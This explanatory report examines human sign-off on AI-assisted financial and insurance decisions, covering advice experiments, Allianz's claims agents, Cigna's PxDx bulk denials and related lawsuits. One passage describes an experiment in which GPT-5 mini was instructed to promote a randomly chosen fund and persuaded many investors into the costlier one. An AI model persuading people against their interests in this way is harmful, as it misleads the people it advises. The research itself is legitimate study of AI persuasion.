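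The researchers also examined why people followed the banker. Psychologists distinguish between persuasion through the content of a message and persuasion through cues such as who delivers it. If content mattered most here, people should have followed the banker because they expected better advice. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that an AI would be right 69 per cent of the time, a banker 65 per cent and a banker with AI 76 per cent. But these guesses did not predict which participants followed the advice, and the banker's effect remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

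The researchers then compared several other explanations, including confidence in the adviser's competence, a sense of shared responsibility and what they call emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content people felt relying on the adviser. Only emotional trust showed a significant pattern. Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, emotional trust was higher when a banker was involved, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker helped mainly by reassuring people.

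This seems plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people followed the banker more. Participants answered the trust questions after making their decisions, so some may have reported feeling comfortable because they had already followed the advice. Adding emotional trust to the regression reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, which leaves most of it unexplained. The sample of 87 people is also too small to rule out the other explanations.

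A larger study, *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024), tested stock market forecasts in four experiments with 3,600 American participants. One experiment used wording from a Goldman Sachs outlook and changed only the stated author, according to *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?* (Dew, 2024). Investors believed human analysts most, then analysts working with AI, and AI alone least, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). The greater trust in analysts working with AI than in AI alone agrees with the German findings. The greater trust in human analysts than in analysts working with AI suggests that disclosing AI can make a human expert somewhat less credible, an effect that was not clear among the savings bank's customers.

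*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) found the reverse. In three experiments with 1,176 participants and real money at stake, people followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Merkle attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Outside finance, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that the label made messages about American policy proposals no less persuasive. The label described "an expert AI model", which may have affected the result.

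### A chatbot that persuades better than people do

These experiments mostly concern who is credited with the advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested what happens when the AI tries to persuade people. The task in their online experiment had a correct answer that did not depend on luck or risk appetite.

Each investor decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers tracking the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3 per cent. Someone investing 45 units at a time gets 43 into the market with A and keeps 91 per cent of the result, which is worth 39.1 units before any market movement. With B the figure is 37.8. The market multiplies both by the same amount, so A is better whatever the index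 does. For someone investing 100 units, B is better, leaving 91.2 units compared with 89.2 for A. B becomes the better choice at just under 67 units.

Some investors chose alone, while others first chatted with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, or with a human adviser. The researchers picked a provider at random, then instructed the chatbot to promote it or paid the human adviser £2.50 if the investor chose it. Of the investors who chose alone, 63.7 per cent picked the better fund.

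| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot beat lay advisers by 10 points when it promoted the better fund and by nearly 14 when it promoted the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 investors were advised by one. With the two chatbot groups combined, the AI led professionals by 6.4 points for the better fund, which was borderline statistically significant, and by 3.6 points for the worse one, which was not significant. The professionals were people who listed their job as financial adviser on a recruitment site, and they were typing to strangers. An adviser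 with a long-standing client might do better.

Being good at the task gave investors limited protection. Among those who had invested enough for B to be the right choice, 87.7 per cent chose it unaided. When a chatbot promoted A, the share fell to about 48 per cent. Investors who were told about a conflict of interest followed the chatbot just as much as the others did. They used the bank's chatbot and knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but they did not know which choice would earn it.

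Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation of the AI's lead. Investors sent the AI and the humans similar numbers of messages. The AI mentioned fees somewhat more often, in 91 per cent of conversations against 81 per cent, but neither the types of argument nor standard measures of language explained its lead. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9. AI conversations averaged 6.2 and human ones 4.7. Accounting for these ratings cut the AI's lead from 12.2 points to 2.2, or to 6.3 when the analysis also included the language measures. This evidence is suggestive at best, since GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own prose, although another company's model gave similar results.

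AI advice may influence people even without good arguments. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues gave 400 South Korean employees one of two fixed AI recommendations for a hypothetical pension, one aggressive and one conservative. No human adviser was involved, and about 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

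### When AI writes the advice and a person puts their name to it

Greubel and colleagues' results are consistent with the savings bank's. The bank's customers saw a rating and a recommendation without an argument, and in the relevant comparison the advice stayed the same while the name attached to it changed. In the fund experiment, the name and the wording changed together, so a chatbot could lose some persuasive power by being a machine and still be more persuasive overall because it argues better. Greubel and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two effects.

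In the copilot model, a client may get both an explanation drafted by a language model and an adviser the client already trusts. None of these experiments tested that combination on real decisions. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) comes closest. It kept the facts and recommendations constant and varied the writing style and the label. Its 285 American participants rated AI-style text about half a standard deviation higher, both for overall quality and for fit with the person's situation, when it had an expert's label than when it had no label. But they rated expert-style text above AI-style text even when neither had a label, so the label was only part of the difference. The participants rated short scenarios and had no money at stake.

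The claim that a human name makes advice more persuasive without making it better therefore has reasonable but limited support. In the online follow-up, both groups received identical advice, so the name could not have improved it. In the branches, the bankers' advice was no more accurate than the AI's, yet customers followed it more. It is still unproven that the name works equally well for bad advice. The four loans behind the main result all came with good advice. Three of the ten recommendations in the online experiment were wrong, but Yang and colleagues do not report the effect on those separately. Greubel and colleagues show that human advisers can lead people to worse funds, but they did not test whether this happened because the advisers were human.

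If a banker's name does increase customers' willingness to follow good and bad advice equally, its value to them depends on the quality of the advice. The estimate from the branches implies that a banker's involvement leads customers to follow a recommendation in 155 more of every 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. If the advice is right in 70 per cent of those cases, about 62 more decisions end up right than before. If it is right in 40 per cent, about 31 more end up wrong.

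The bank's customers also could not tell how much work the banker had done. They knew that a banker had made the final decision, but they did not see the AI's original rating or the banker's changes. A banker who had signed without reading would probably have reassured them just as well. Approval without review could therefore be worse for customers than openly automated advice, because they would follow the advice more readily without getting the check they thought they had. The bank would see a high take-up rate as a success whether or not bankers had reviewed the advice.

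Customer complaints might not reveal the problem. In the fund experiment, investors who used the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms screen recommendations before clients see them. If a cheaper equivalent would leave the client better off in every case, the firm should not recommend the costlier product unless it documents a reason specific to that client. Software could do much of the fee screening. It would have caught every bad recommendation in their experiment, but not the savings bank's mistakes, because nobody could know in advance which borrowers would default.

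## Allianz in Australia: AI agents assess small claims and a person authorises payment

Most of the facts needed to settle a small insurance claim already exist when the customer files it, whereas a lender has to predict whether a borrower will default. Allianz, a German insurer, built Project Nemo for such small claims and launched it in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when bad weather cuts the power. The software assesses each claim and proposes a payment, and a claims professional decides whether to make it.

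The claims are small, but many arrive at once after a storm, when staff are busy with claims for damaged houses. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (November 2025) describes Nemo as seven AI agents that each do part of the work. Allianz does not name the models the agents use or say which agents use a language model.

### One claim from filing to payment

Allianz illustrates the process with a customer called Laura, whose home in Adelaide loses power for 20 hours in a storm. She loses AUD 250 worth of food and files a claim online.

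A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoiled in severe weather. The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim, and the fraud agent looks for signs of fraud. The payout agent works out the sum and reports it to the planner. Finally, the audit agent reviews the process, summarises what the other agents decided and passes the summary to a person, who decides on the payment.

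These checks don't fully verify Laura's claim. A storm over Adelaide does not prove that her street lost power for long enough to spoil food, and Allianz mentions no check against the electricity network's outage records. Weather data also can't show what was in the fridge, so the insurer depends on Laura's word and any photographs or receipts she sends. For AUD 250, it may not be worth collecting more evidence.

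The person who authorises payment reads a summary written by part of the system that assessed the claim. Suppose the coverage agent reads an outdated version of Laura's policy, which limits cover for spoiled food to AUD 200, while the current version allows AUD 500. The payout agent proposes AUD 200, and the audit agent correctly reports that this matches the limit in the outdated version. The reviewer could catch the mistake by opening the current policy, but not from the summary, because it relies on the outdated one.

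Allianz does not say whether reviewers can open the policy, the weather data or the customer's documents, or how often they do. It has not published how long a review takes or how often the reviewer changes the recommendation. It also has not published the number of claims Nemo has handled, the share Nemo proposed to refuse or its error rate. People outside the company therefore cannot apply the accuracy test to Nemo or rule out nominal approval.

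### What the speed figures measure

Allianz says less than five minutes pass between the customer filing a claim and the final human review. In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* put the overall processing time for claims under AUD 500 at less than one day, down from around seven days.

The November article gave the old time as "four days or more" and the reduction as 80 per cent. An 80 per cent cut would reduce four days to about 19 hours but seven days to nearly a day and a half, so the two accounts probably use different baselines. Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious in April, when it described the system as "piloted in Australia" with "the potential to" cut average times by around 80 per cent. The trade press has added no independent measurements, and Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* repeats the company's figures.

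Most of the time saved was probably waiting time, since Allianz attributes the old delays to staff putting more complex claims first. If a claim now takes twelve hours, the agents' five minutes are less than 1 per cent of that. The rest is the wait for a reviewer, the review and the payment. The review itself could take ten seconds or ten minutes and still be consistent with the published times.

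If 3,000 claims arrive in the week after a storm, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 25 hours, which one person can manage. At six minutes each, it takes 300 hours, a full week's work for eight people. If a reviewer costs AUD 60 an hour, a six-minute review costs AUD 6 and pays for itself only if it prevents a mistaken payment of AUD 250 about once in every 42 claims. If the software makes mistakes less often than that, the insurer has a financial reason to rush the review or drop it.

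Thomas Baach, a managing director at Allianz's technology arm, says automating small claims frees capacity for "the big stuff". Employers can also use the time saved to reduce staff. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reported in July that Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance business, planned the cuts as it adopted AI. Allianz Partners does not run Nemo, but the group is exploring similar agents for travel delay claims, among others.

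The March statement describes two safeguards. Staff receive training in how to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations, and management dashboards compare the AI's output with actual claim outcomes. The dashboards could reveal a sudden fault. But if the recorded outcome is the reviewer's decision, a reviewer who accepts every recommendation will produce a perfect match, even when the AI is wrong. Measuring accuracy would require an independent review of a sample of claims.

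Whether a person approves every payment is also less clear than it was in November. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said then that "payout decisions are never automated". The March statement says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but it doesn't say who deals with approvals. It defines human oversight as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene, which would not require anyone to approve each claim. A claims professional may still approve every payment, with a more experienced colleague taking the potential rejections. That is the more natural reading, since Allianz has not withdrawn Janssen's statement.

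Even so, the company's ambitions fit poorly with a rule that a person must approve every payment. *Trust as a Strategy* (Stockheim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Sirma Boshnakova, a member of the management board, said AI would let Allianz help customers on Sunday evenings "even when no employees are working". She was talking about AI across the business, but under Janssen's rule Laura would have to wait for her money until somebody was at work.

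### Pet claims without a reviewer, motor claims with an adjuster

In German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7 per cent of claims fully automatically in 2025, with no person authorising payment. The customer uploads a vet's invoice, and software extracts the text. AI models then validate details such as the invoice date and policy number and compare them with the policy. If the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. Otherwise the customer usually has the money within hours. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* adds that staff regularly check samples and that a person always takes over when a customer complains.

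The automated half of these claims falls outside the copilot model, because no professional decides the individual case. Allianz assigns each of these claims to either software or a person, whereas under Nemo the two share the work on every claim. This approach has some merit, because staff can concentrate on the harder claims and Allianz tells customers in its privacy notice that software may decide alone.

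Allianz's Insurance Copilot leaves much more to the professional. Allianz launched this language model tool for claims adjusters in 2024, initially for motor claims in Austria, and later extended it to property claims. It summarises the claim and the contract, compares invoices with the description of the incident, flags discrepancies and suggests next steps. It also drafts emails, a simple use that became popular although Allianz had designed the tool for complex claims. The adjuster can ask it questions, is supposed to verify its output, and decides on coverage and payment.

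An adjuster who works through a claim this way has more chances to notice a gap than someone who receives a finished summary. Allianz has published no accuracy figures for the Copilot either, so it is unknown whether adjusters do notice more gaps. The company's preliminary estimate of "a very profitable business case" is based on higher productivity and less overpayment.

### Why possible refusals go to people

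The March statement presents the escalation of possible refusals as proof that human oversight "remains decisive". It doesn't argue the point at length, but its emphasis on trust, and on judgement and empathy in sensitive cases, suggests the reasoning. If Nemo wrongly approves Laura's claim, Allianz loses AUD 250, which is trivial for an insurer with more than four million Australian policyholders, but after a wrongful refusal Laura bears the loss and has to argue with a large company soon after a storm. A claimant whose claim succeeds in full has nothing to contest and mainly wants the money quickly.

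Some American states require a person to make certain denials. German data protection law has made an exception for automated insurance decisions that grant the customer's request. GDV, the German insurers' association, has asked for the law to allow insurers to fully automate all claims checks.

Reviewing only the possible refusals also makes better use of limited time. Suppose Nemo assesses 1,000 claims and proposes to pay 940 and refuse 60. A reviewer with six hours could spend about 22 seconds on each claim, barely enough to read a summary. Reviewing only the 60 proposed refusals would allow six minutes each, enough to open the policy and perhaps telephone the customer. The recruitment manager in the ICO's case study did the reverse and only glanced at the likely rejections.

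Insurers have commonly paid claims below a threshold without checking them, according to InsureTech Connect's *From Manual Adjudication to Fully Autonomous Coverage Decisions*, a promotional page for a webinar. Automatic payment therefore doesn't always replace careful human review. Nemo, which checks coverage, weather and fraud, is stricter than paying without checks.

The protection for claimants still depends on how the handler treats a possible refusal. A handler who sees only claims that the software doubts may start to look for reasons to refuse them, and automation bias would make refusal more likely still. It would help to know what share of these claims handlers eventually pay. If they pay none, either the software is very accurate or the handlers aren't really reviewing the claims. Some claims may also never reach a handler, because a customer who has lost AUD 90 of food may give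 up when asked for another photograph, even though the claim hasn't been refused.

### Errors that pass as approvals

Suppose that 20 of the 60 proposed refusals are wrong, and so are 30 of the 940 proposed payments. If a person reviews the refusals and corrects every error, accuracy rises from 95 to 97 per cent, but all 30 mistaken payments remain. Sending only possible refusals to a person affects the main errors as follows.

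| Error | Does a person see the claim before payment? | What else could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The system proposes to refuse a valid claim | Yes | A complaint |
| The system pays a valid claim too little | Only if a reduced payment counts as a possible refusal | A complaint, if the customer notices, or a sample check |
| The system pays a valid claim too much | No | A sample check |
| The system pays a false claim | Only if the fraud check flags it | A sample check or a comparison across claims |

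Underpayment is the hardest of these to classify because it approves part of a claim and refuses the rest. Allianz does not say whether a claim would go to an experienced handler if, for example, Laura asked for AUD 250 and Nemo proposed AUD 180.

Pet insurance leaves more room for such mistakes. Under the policies Allianz introduced in February 2026, customers can choose to pay 10 or 20 per cent of each bill themselves, up to a cap per invoice (Fiedler, 2026, *Allianz Versicherungs-AG überarbeitet Tierkrankenversicherung und erweitert Tarifstruktur*). If the cap were €250, a customer with a 20 per cent share and a €2,000 bill would be owed €1,750. Software that missed the cap would pay €1,600, and the claim would still count towards the automated total.

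People make these mistakes too. Hollard, another insurer in Australia, tested an AI tool that summarises claim files. The tool found cases where Hollard had failed to deduct an excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears, and others where it had deducted one wrongly, according to iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division*. But the tool was poor at detecting sentiment and sometimes missed signs that a customer might be vulnerable. An insurer that pays claims automatically could also miss those signs, even if it pays the correct sum.

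Customers will report only some underpayments, because they need to know the policy well enough to spot one and care enough to pursue it. Surveys of claimants can miss the rest. Allianz UK's *Nine in ten claimants say their insurance paid out* (2026) found that 90 per cent of recent claimants said their insurer had paid "in full or in part", which includes anyone who received only part of what they were owed.

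Insurers have a stronger incentive to look for overpayments than for underpayments, because overpayments cost them money. The InsureTech Connect page links an AI product in use at Allianz to a targeted profit increase of €300 million by 2027, partly through reducing "leakage", the industry's term for money lost through errors in handling claims. Allianz has announced no comparable target for finding customers it has underpaid. The page also describes the product's coverage decisions as "fully autonomous", which is hard to reconcile with Allianz's statement that employees remain the final decision-makers. The page is marketing and does not specify which claims the product decides or whether anyone approves them.

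The low value of each claim limits the loss from a single fraud but not the total. A thousand false claims of AUD 450 would cost AUD 450,000, and claims from every address in the storm's path could pass the weather check. Having a person approve each payment would not help much, because someone reading one summary at a time is unlikely to notice the same photograph in ten claims. Software that compares claims is better suited to this. In Britain, Allianz uses a machine learning tool called Incognito to flag suspicious claims, which then go to fraud experts, according to Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz Two Use Cases*. The experts will miss any fraud the tool doesn't flag unless they also check claims it passed.

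Random checks of paid claims would cover all these errors if staff work from the full file and look for underpayment as well as overpayment. If staff recheck as few as 300 randomly chosen payments and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. Allianz has not published the size or results of its sample checks on pet claims, or said how it samples Nemo's approvals.

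These checks will matter more as the sums grow. If an insurer underpaid a €5,000 hospital bill by a tenth, the patient would lose €500, more than Laura's entire claim. In January 2026 Allianz announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to build agents for work that includes motor and health claims, with employees taking over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". The partners also plan systems that log every decision with its rationale and data source, which would make payments easier to recheck.

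## Cigna: doctors who signed algorithm-selected denials in bulk

Cigna, an American health insurer, built a system that approves some routine claims automatically and sends possible refusals to its own doctors. Allianz presents a similar division of work as a safeguard for customers. A 2023 investigation reported that Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Patients sued, and their case depends largely on whether such a signature counts as a doctor's decision. Cigna disputes the account, and no court has yet ruled on what its doctors did.

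### How a claim reached the doctor

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It follows rules and does not learn from past claims or estimate probabilities as a scoring model does. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considered each one acceptable. The software checks whether the procedure and diagnosis on a claim are paired on that list. If they are, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, for denial as not medically necessary.

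In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though much simpler than a neural network. The simplicity makes little difference to the doctor's role, because the software still selects the claim and proposes the result.

A matcher treats patients with the same codes alike. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, describes the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to document a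 deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered the records and still reached the same result as the matcher, so reading a patient's records does not guarantee a good review.

The system made denials much cheaper. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, involving a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For small claims, it was cheaper to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nervous system test that it was paying for without review. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on each claim.

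### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in one month. The patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the total and the average but cites the article for them, so it is not independent evidence.

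At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. A doctor working eight hours a day would work 328 hours in two months with 41 working days, so a single doctor could have signed all the denials in less than a third of that time. Longer reviews would have required many more doctors.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months | Largest share of claims that could have taken this long, given an average of 1.2 seconds |
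|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 | All |
| 10 seconds | 833 hours | 2.5 | 12% |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 76 | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated using only the average. If more than 2 per cent of the claims had taken a minute or longer, those claims alone would have pushed the average above 1.2 seconds. So if the reported figure is right, at least 98 per cent of the denials took less than a minute.

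The average of 1.2 seconds per claim could describe doctors who glanced at every claim, or doctors who studied one in 300 and signed the other denials unread. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim. At that speed, 299,000 denials would take about 17 of the doctors' 100 hours, leaving enough time to spend five minutes on each of the other 1,000.

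Working in batches also makes time per claim harder to interpret. Suppose a batch contains 50 claims for the same test and the same diagnosis. A doctor could spend a minute considering whether that diagnosis ever justifies the test and then refuse all 50, an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctor would have made a real medical assessment of the rule, which Cigna had already assessed when it wrote the list, but would not know whether any of the 50 patients had a good reason to be an exception. It is unclear whether Cigna grouped claims this way.

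The short review times are much better evidence that the doctors' approval was nominal than that the denials were wrong. A carefully written list could be right most of the time, even if doctors never override it, and neither Cigna nor the patients have published an error rate.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the number of denials provides a separate check. According to the spreadsheet ProPublica saw, the medical director with 60,000 denials in a month had 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. Even working full-time on nothing else, that doctor would have had just under ten seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about it. If the count is right, this doctor would have had no time to read patients' files, even if the true average was eight times the reported one.

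### Cigna's account

Cigna gives a fuller defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. Cigna says it designed PxDx to speed up approval of covered, medically necessary services. By its account, the system also identifies claims that lack the diagnosis codes or other criteria its coverage policies require, and sends them to medical directors "for their review and sign-off". Cigna's formal answer says it has used PxDx for "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments".

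Cigna said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approved the denial if they agreed. It said they could work quickly because the policies already reflected peer-reviewed research. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and called the reporting "biased and incomplete".

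Cigna also argues that patients lose less than the lawsuit suggests. It says PxDx reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Most of its contracts with doctors and laboratories in its network protect patients from being billed for the unpaid amount. Patients who went outside the network may not have received a bill or paid one. The denial letters include the reason and appeal instructions, and Cigna says its medical directors can and would reverse a denial if they receive evidence that the service was necessary.

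Parts of this defence are persuasive. A matcher can both speed up approvals and make refusals cheaper, and a plan that pays for unnecessary tests passes the cost on to its members. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna "had a right to deny", and that having doctors review each one by hand would add administrative expense. But Ron Howrigon, another former executive, said Cigna had previously paid these claims. The nerve test fits his account, since Cigna was already paying for it in every case, so using PxDx could only have added refusals.

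The list of what medical directors saw is less reassuring, because it consists mainly of information PxDx had already compared and does not mention the patient's medical record. Like the German bankers judging loans, a doctor who sees only the information the software used has little to add. More time would help only if the doctor also opened the patient's record or contacted whoever ordered the test.

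The right to appeal protects patients who use it. Cigna estimated in a corporate document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 denials would stand whether or not they were right. The complaint puts the share at roughly 0.2 per cent, but that figure comes from research on insurance bought through public marketplaces and does not measure appeals against PxDx. Many people may decide that appealing a bill of a few hundred dollars is not worth the trouble.

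### What the court decided in March 2025

By 2024 six patients were suing Cigna in the federal case *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss it. When ruling on such a request, a judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Two of the three claims rested on ERISA, the federal law that governs employee benefit plans.

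| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the refused benefits, under ERISA | Failed for all six patients | They identified no plan term that entitled them to the treatment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Survived for three patients | Their plans allegedly promised a decision by a medical director |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Survived for two patients | State law reserves such denials to qualified health professionals |

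According to the complaint, Cigna's policies say that determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx. Courts often defer to an administrator's reading of a benefit plan, and Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that the most deferential standard applied. He still rejected Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

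The promise let patients challenge how Cigna made a decision without proving that the decision was wrong. To recover the cost of a test, they had to show that their plan covered it, and they had not done so. For the fiduciary claim, they only had to allege that the plan promised a doctor's determination and that Cigna substituted an algorithm's. That claim lets them seek an order making Cigna change its process, which would help future claimants but would not by itself pay anyone's old bill.

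This part of the fiduciary claim depended on the plans' wording. It would have been much weaker if the plans had said that software might determine medical necessity, though Cigna would still have had to comply with state law.

Drozd relied on the allegations that doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim and did not open the files to decide whether the lawsuit could continue, but he did not find that they were true. He considered evidence on one factual question, whether PxDx had processed the claims of three of the patients. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The patients offered no contrary evidence, and the court found no genuine dispute that their claims had not gone through PxDx. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. In its motion, Cigna (2024) said it had refused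 to pay for her two ultrasounds because her plan did not cover them.

Patients evidently find it hard to tell how an insurer reached its decision, even when the insurer names the system. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, alleged that a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what Cigna was doing only from the 2023 article. Cigna denies sending that letter. The court ruled that, by his own account of the letter, he had brought his California claim too late. It allowed his fiduciary claim to continue because seeing the name PxDx did not necessarily mean he knew about the alleged breach.

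### The case in 2026

The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, lists only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, whose claim was for a vitamin D test, as plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The parties are sharing this work with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

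The patients want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. In August, both sides proposed a timetable under which the patients would file their arguments for this by 29 October 2026, Cigna would respond in January 2027, and the patients would reply in March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027, and the proposal did not list a new date.

The patients say the case suits a class action because Cigna applied the same process to everyone. Cigna replies that each service has its own coverage policy and that the reasons for denial differ "from claim to claim". This is a reasonable objection to deciding thousands of claims together in court, but it also seems to be a reason for doctors to take time to consider each claim rather than sign denials in batches.

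The average review time doesn't show whether doctors opened files, how Cigna assembled the batches or how often a medical director paid a claim that PxDx had marked for denial, but computer logs might. Checking a sample of denials against the full medical records would show how many in the sample were wrong.

### UnitedHealth and the pressure to follow a prediction

Professionals can also lose control of a decision when their employer presses them to follow a tool's prediction. In Minnesota, patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, another American insurer, over care after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a predictive tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to refuse care, and that it pressed staff to keep patients' stays to the length the tool predicted.

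UnitedHealth responds that the tool does not decide coverage. It told the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota that the plaintiffs were relying on a "faulty premise", according to the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, has said the same.

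Even if UnitedHealth is right about this, the tool could have influenced decisions. An employee with full access to a patient's records and formal authority to depart from a prediction might still follow it for fear of a poor evaluation. Cigna's doctors allegedly looked at too little information to have grounds for an override, while UnitedHealth staff who had such grounds could allegedly expect to be penalized for acting on them.

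The order of March 2026 may produce evidence on this. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from November 2017 onward on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. UnitedHealth must also disclose whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it expected and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company does not have to provide the source code or the data behind the predictions. Comparing personnel documents from before and after July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, could show whether the incentives changed.

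The order also refers to a Senate investigation, which reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it does not show that the tool caused the increase, since UnitedHealth could have tightened its policies at the same time. It also does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

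As at Cigna, the surviving claims depend on what the insurer promised. UnitedHealth said in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' other claims, but the court let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract by using AI instead. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

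The parties also disagree about whether members lost money by not getting a human decision. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were meant to buy a review process they did not get. On this theory, even members whose denials were medically correct could have lost money. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that it raised the defence more than a year too late.

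## State laws that require a person to make the decision to deny a claim

The patients suing Cigna can challenge how it reached its decisions partly because their plans allegedly promised that a medical director would make them. Several American states have written a similar requirement into law, which protects claimants whatever their policies say. Most of these laws apply only to health insurance. Florida's House Bill 527, one of the most detailed attempts, would have covered most kinds of insurance. It passed the state's House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026 but died in the Senate eight days later.

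### The adjuster's duties under Florida's bill

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have let insurers use AI to process claims and recommend denials, but only a "qualified human professional" could have denied all or part of a claim or reduced the payment. The bill defined this professional as someone with authority under the Florida Insurance Code to adjust or deny claims who could exercise it over the claim in question. It required no further expertise, so an adjuster could have denied a storm damage claim, and denying a health claim would not have required a doctor.

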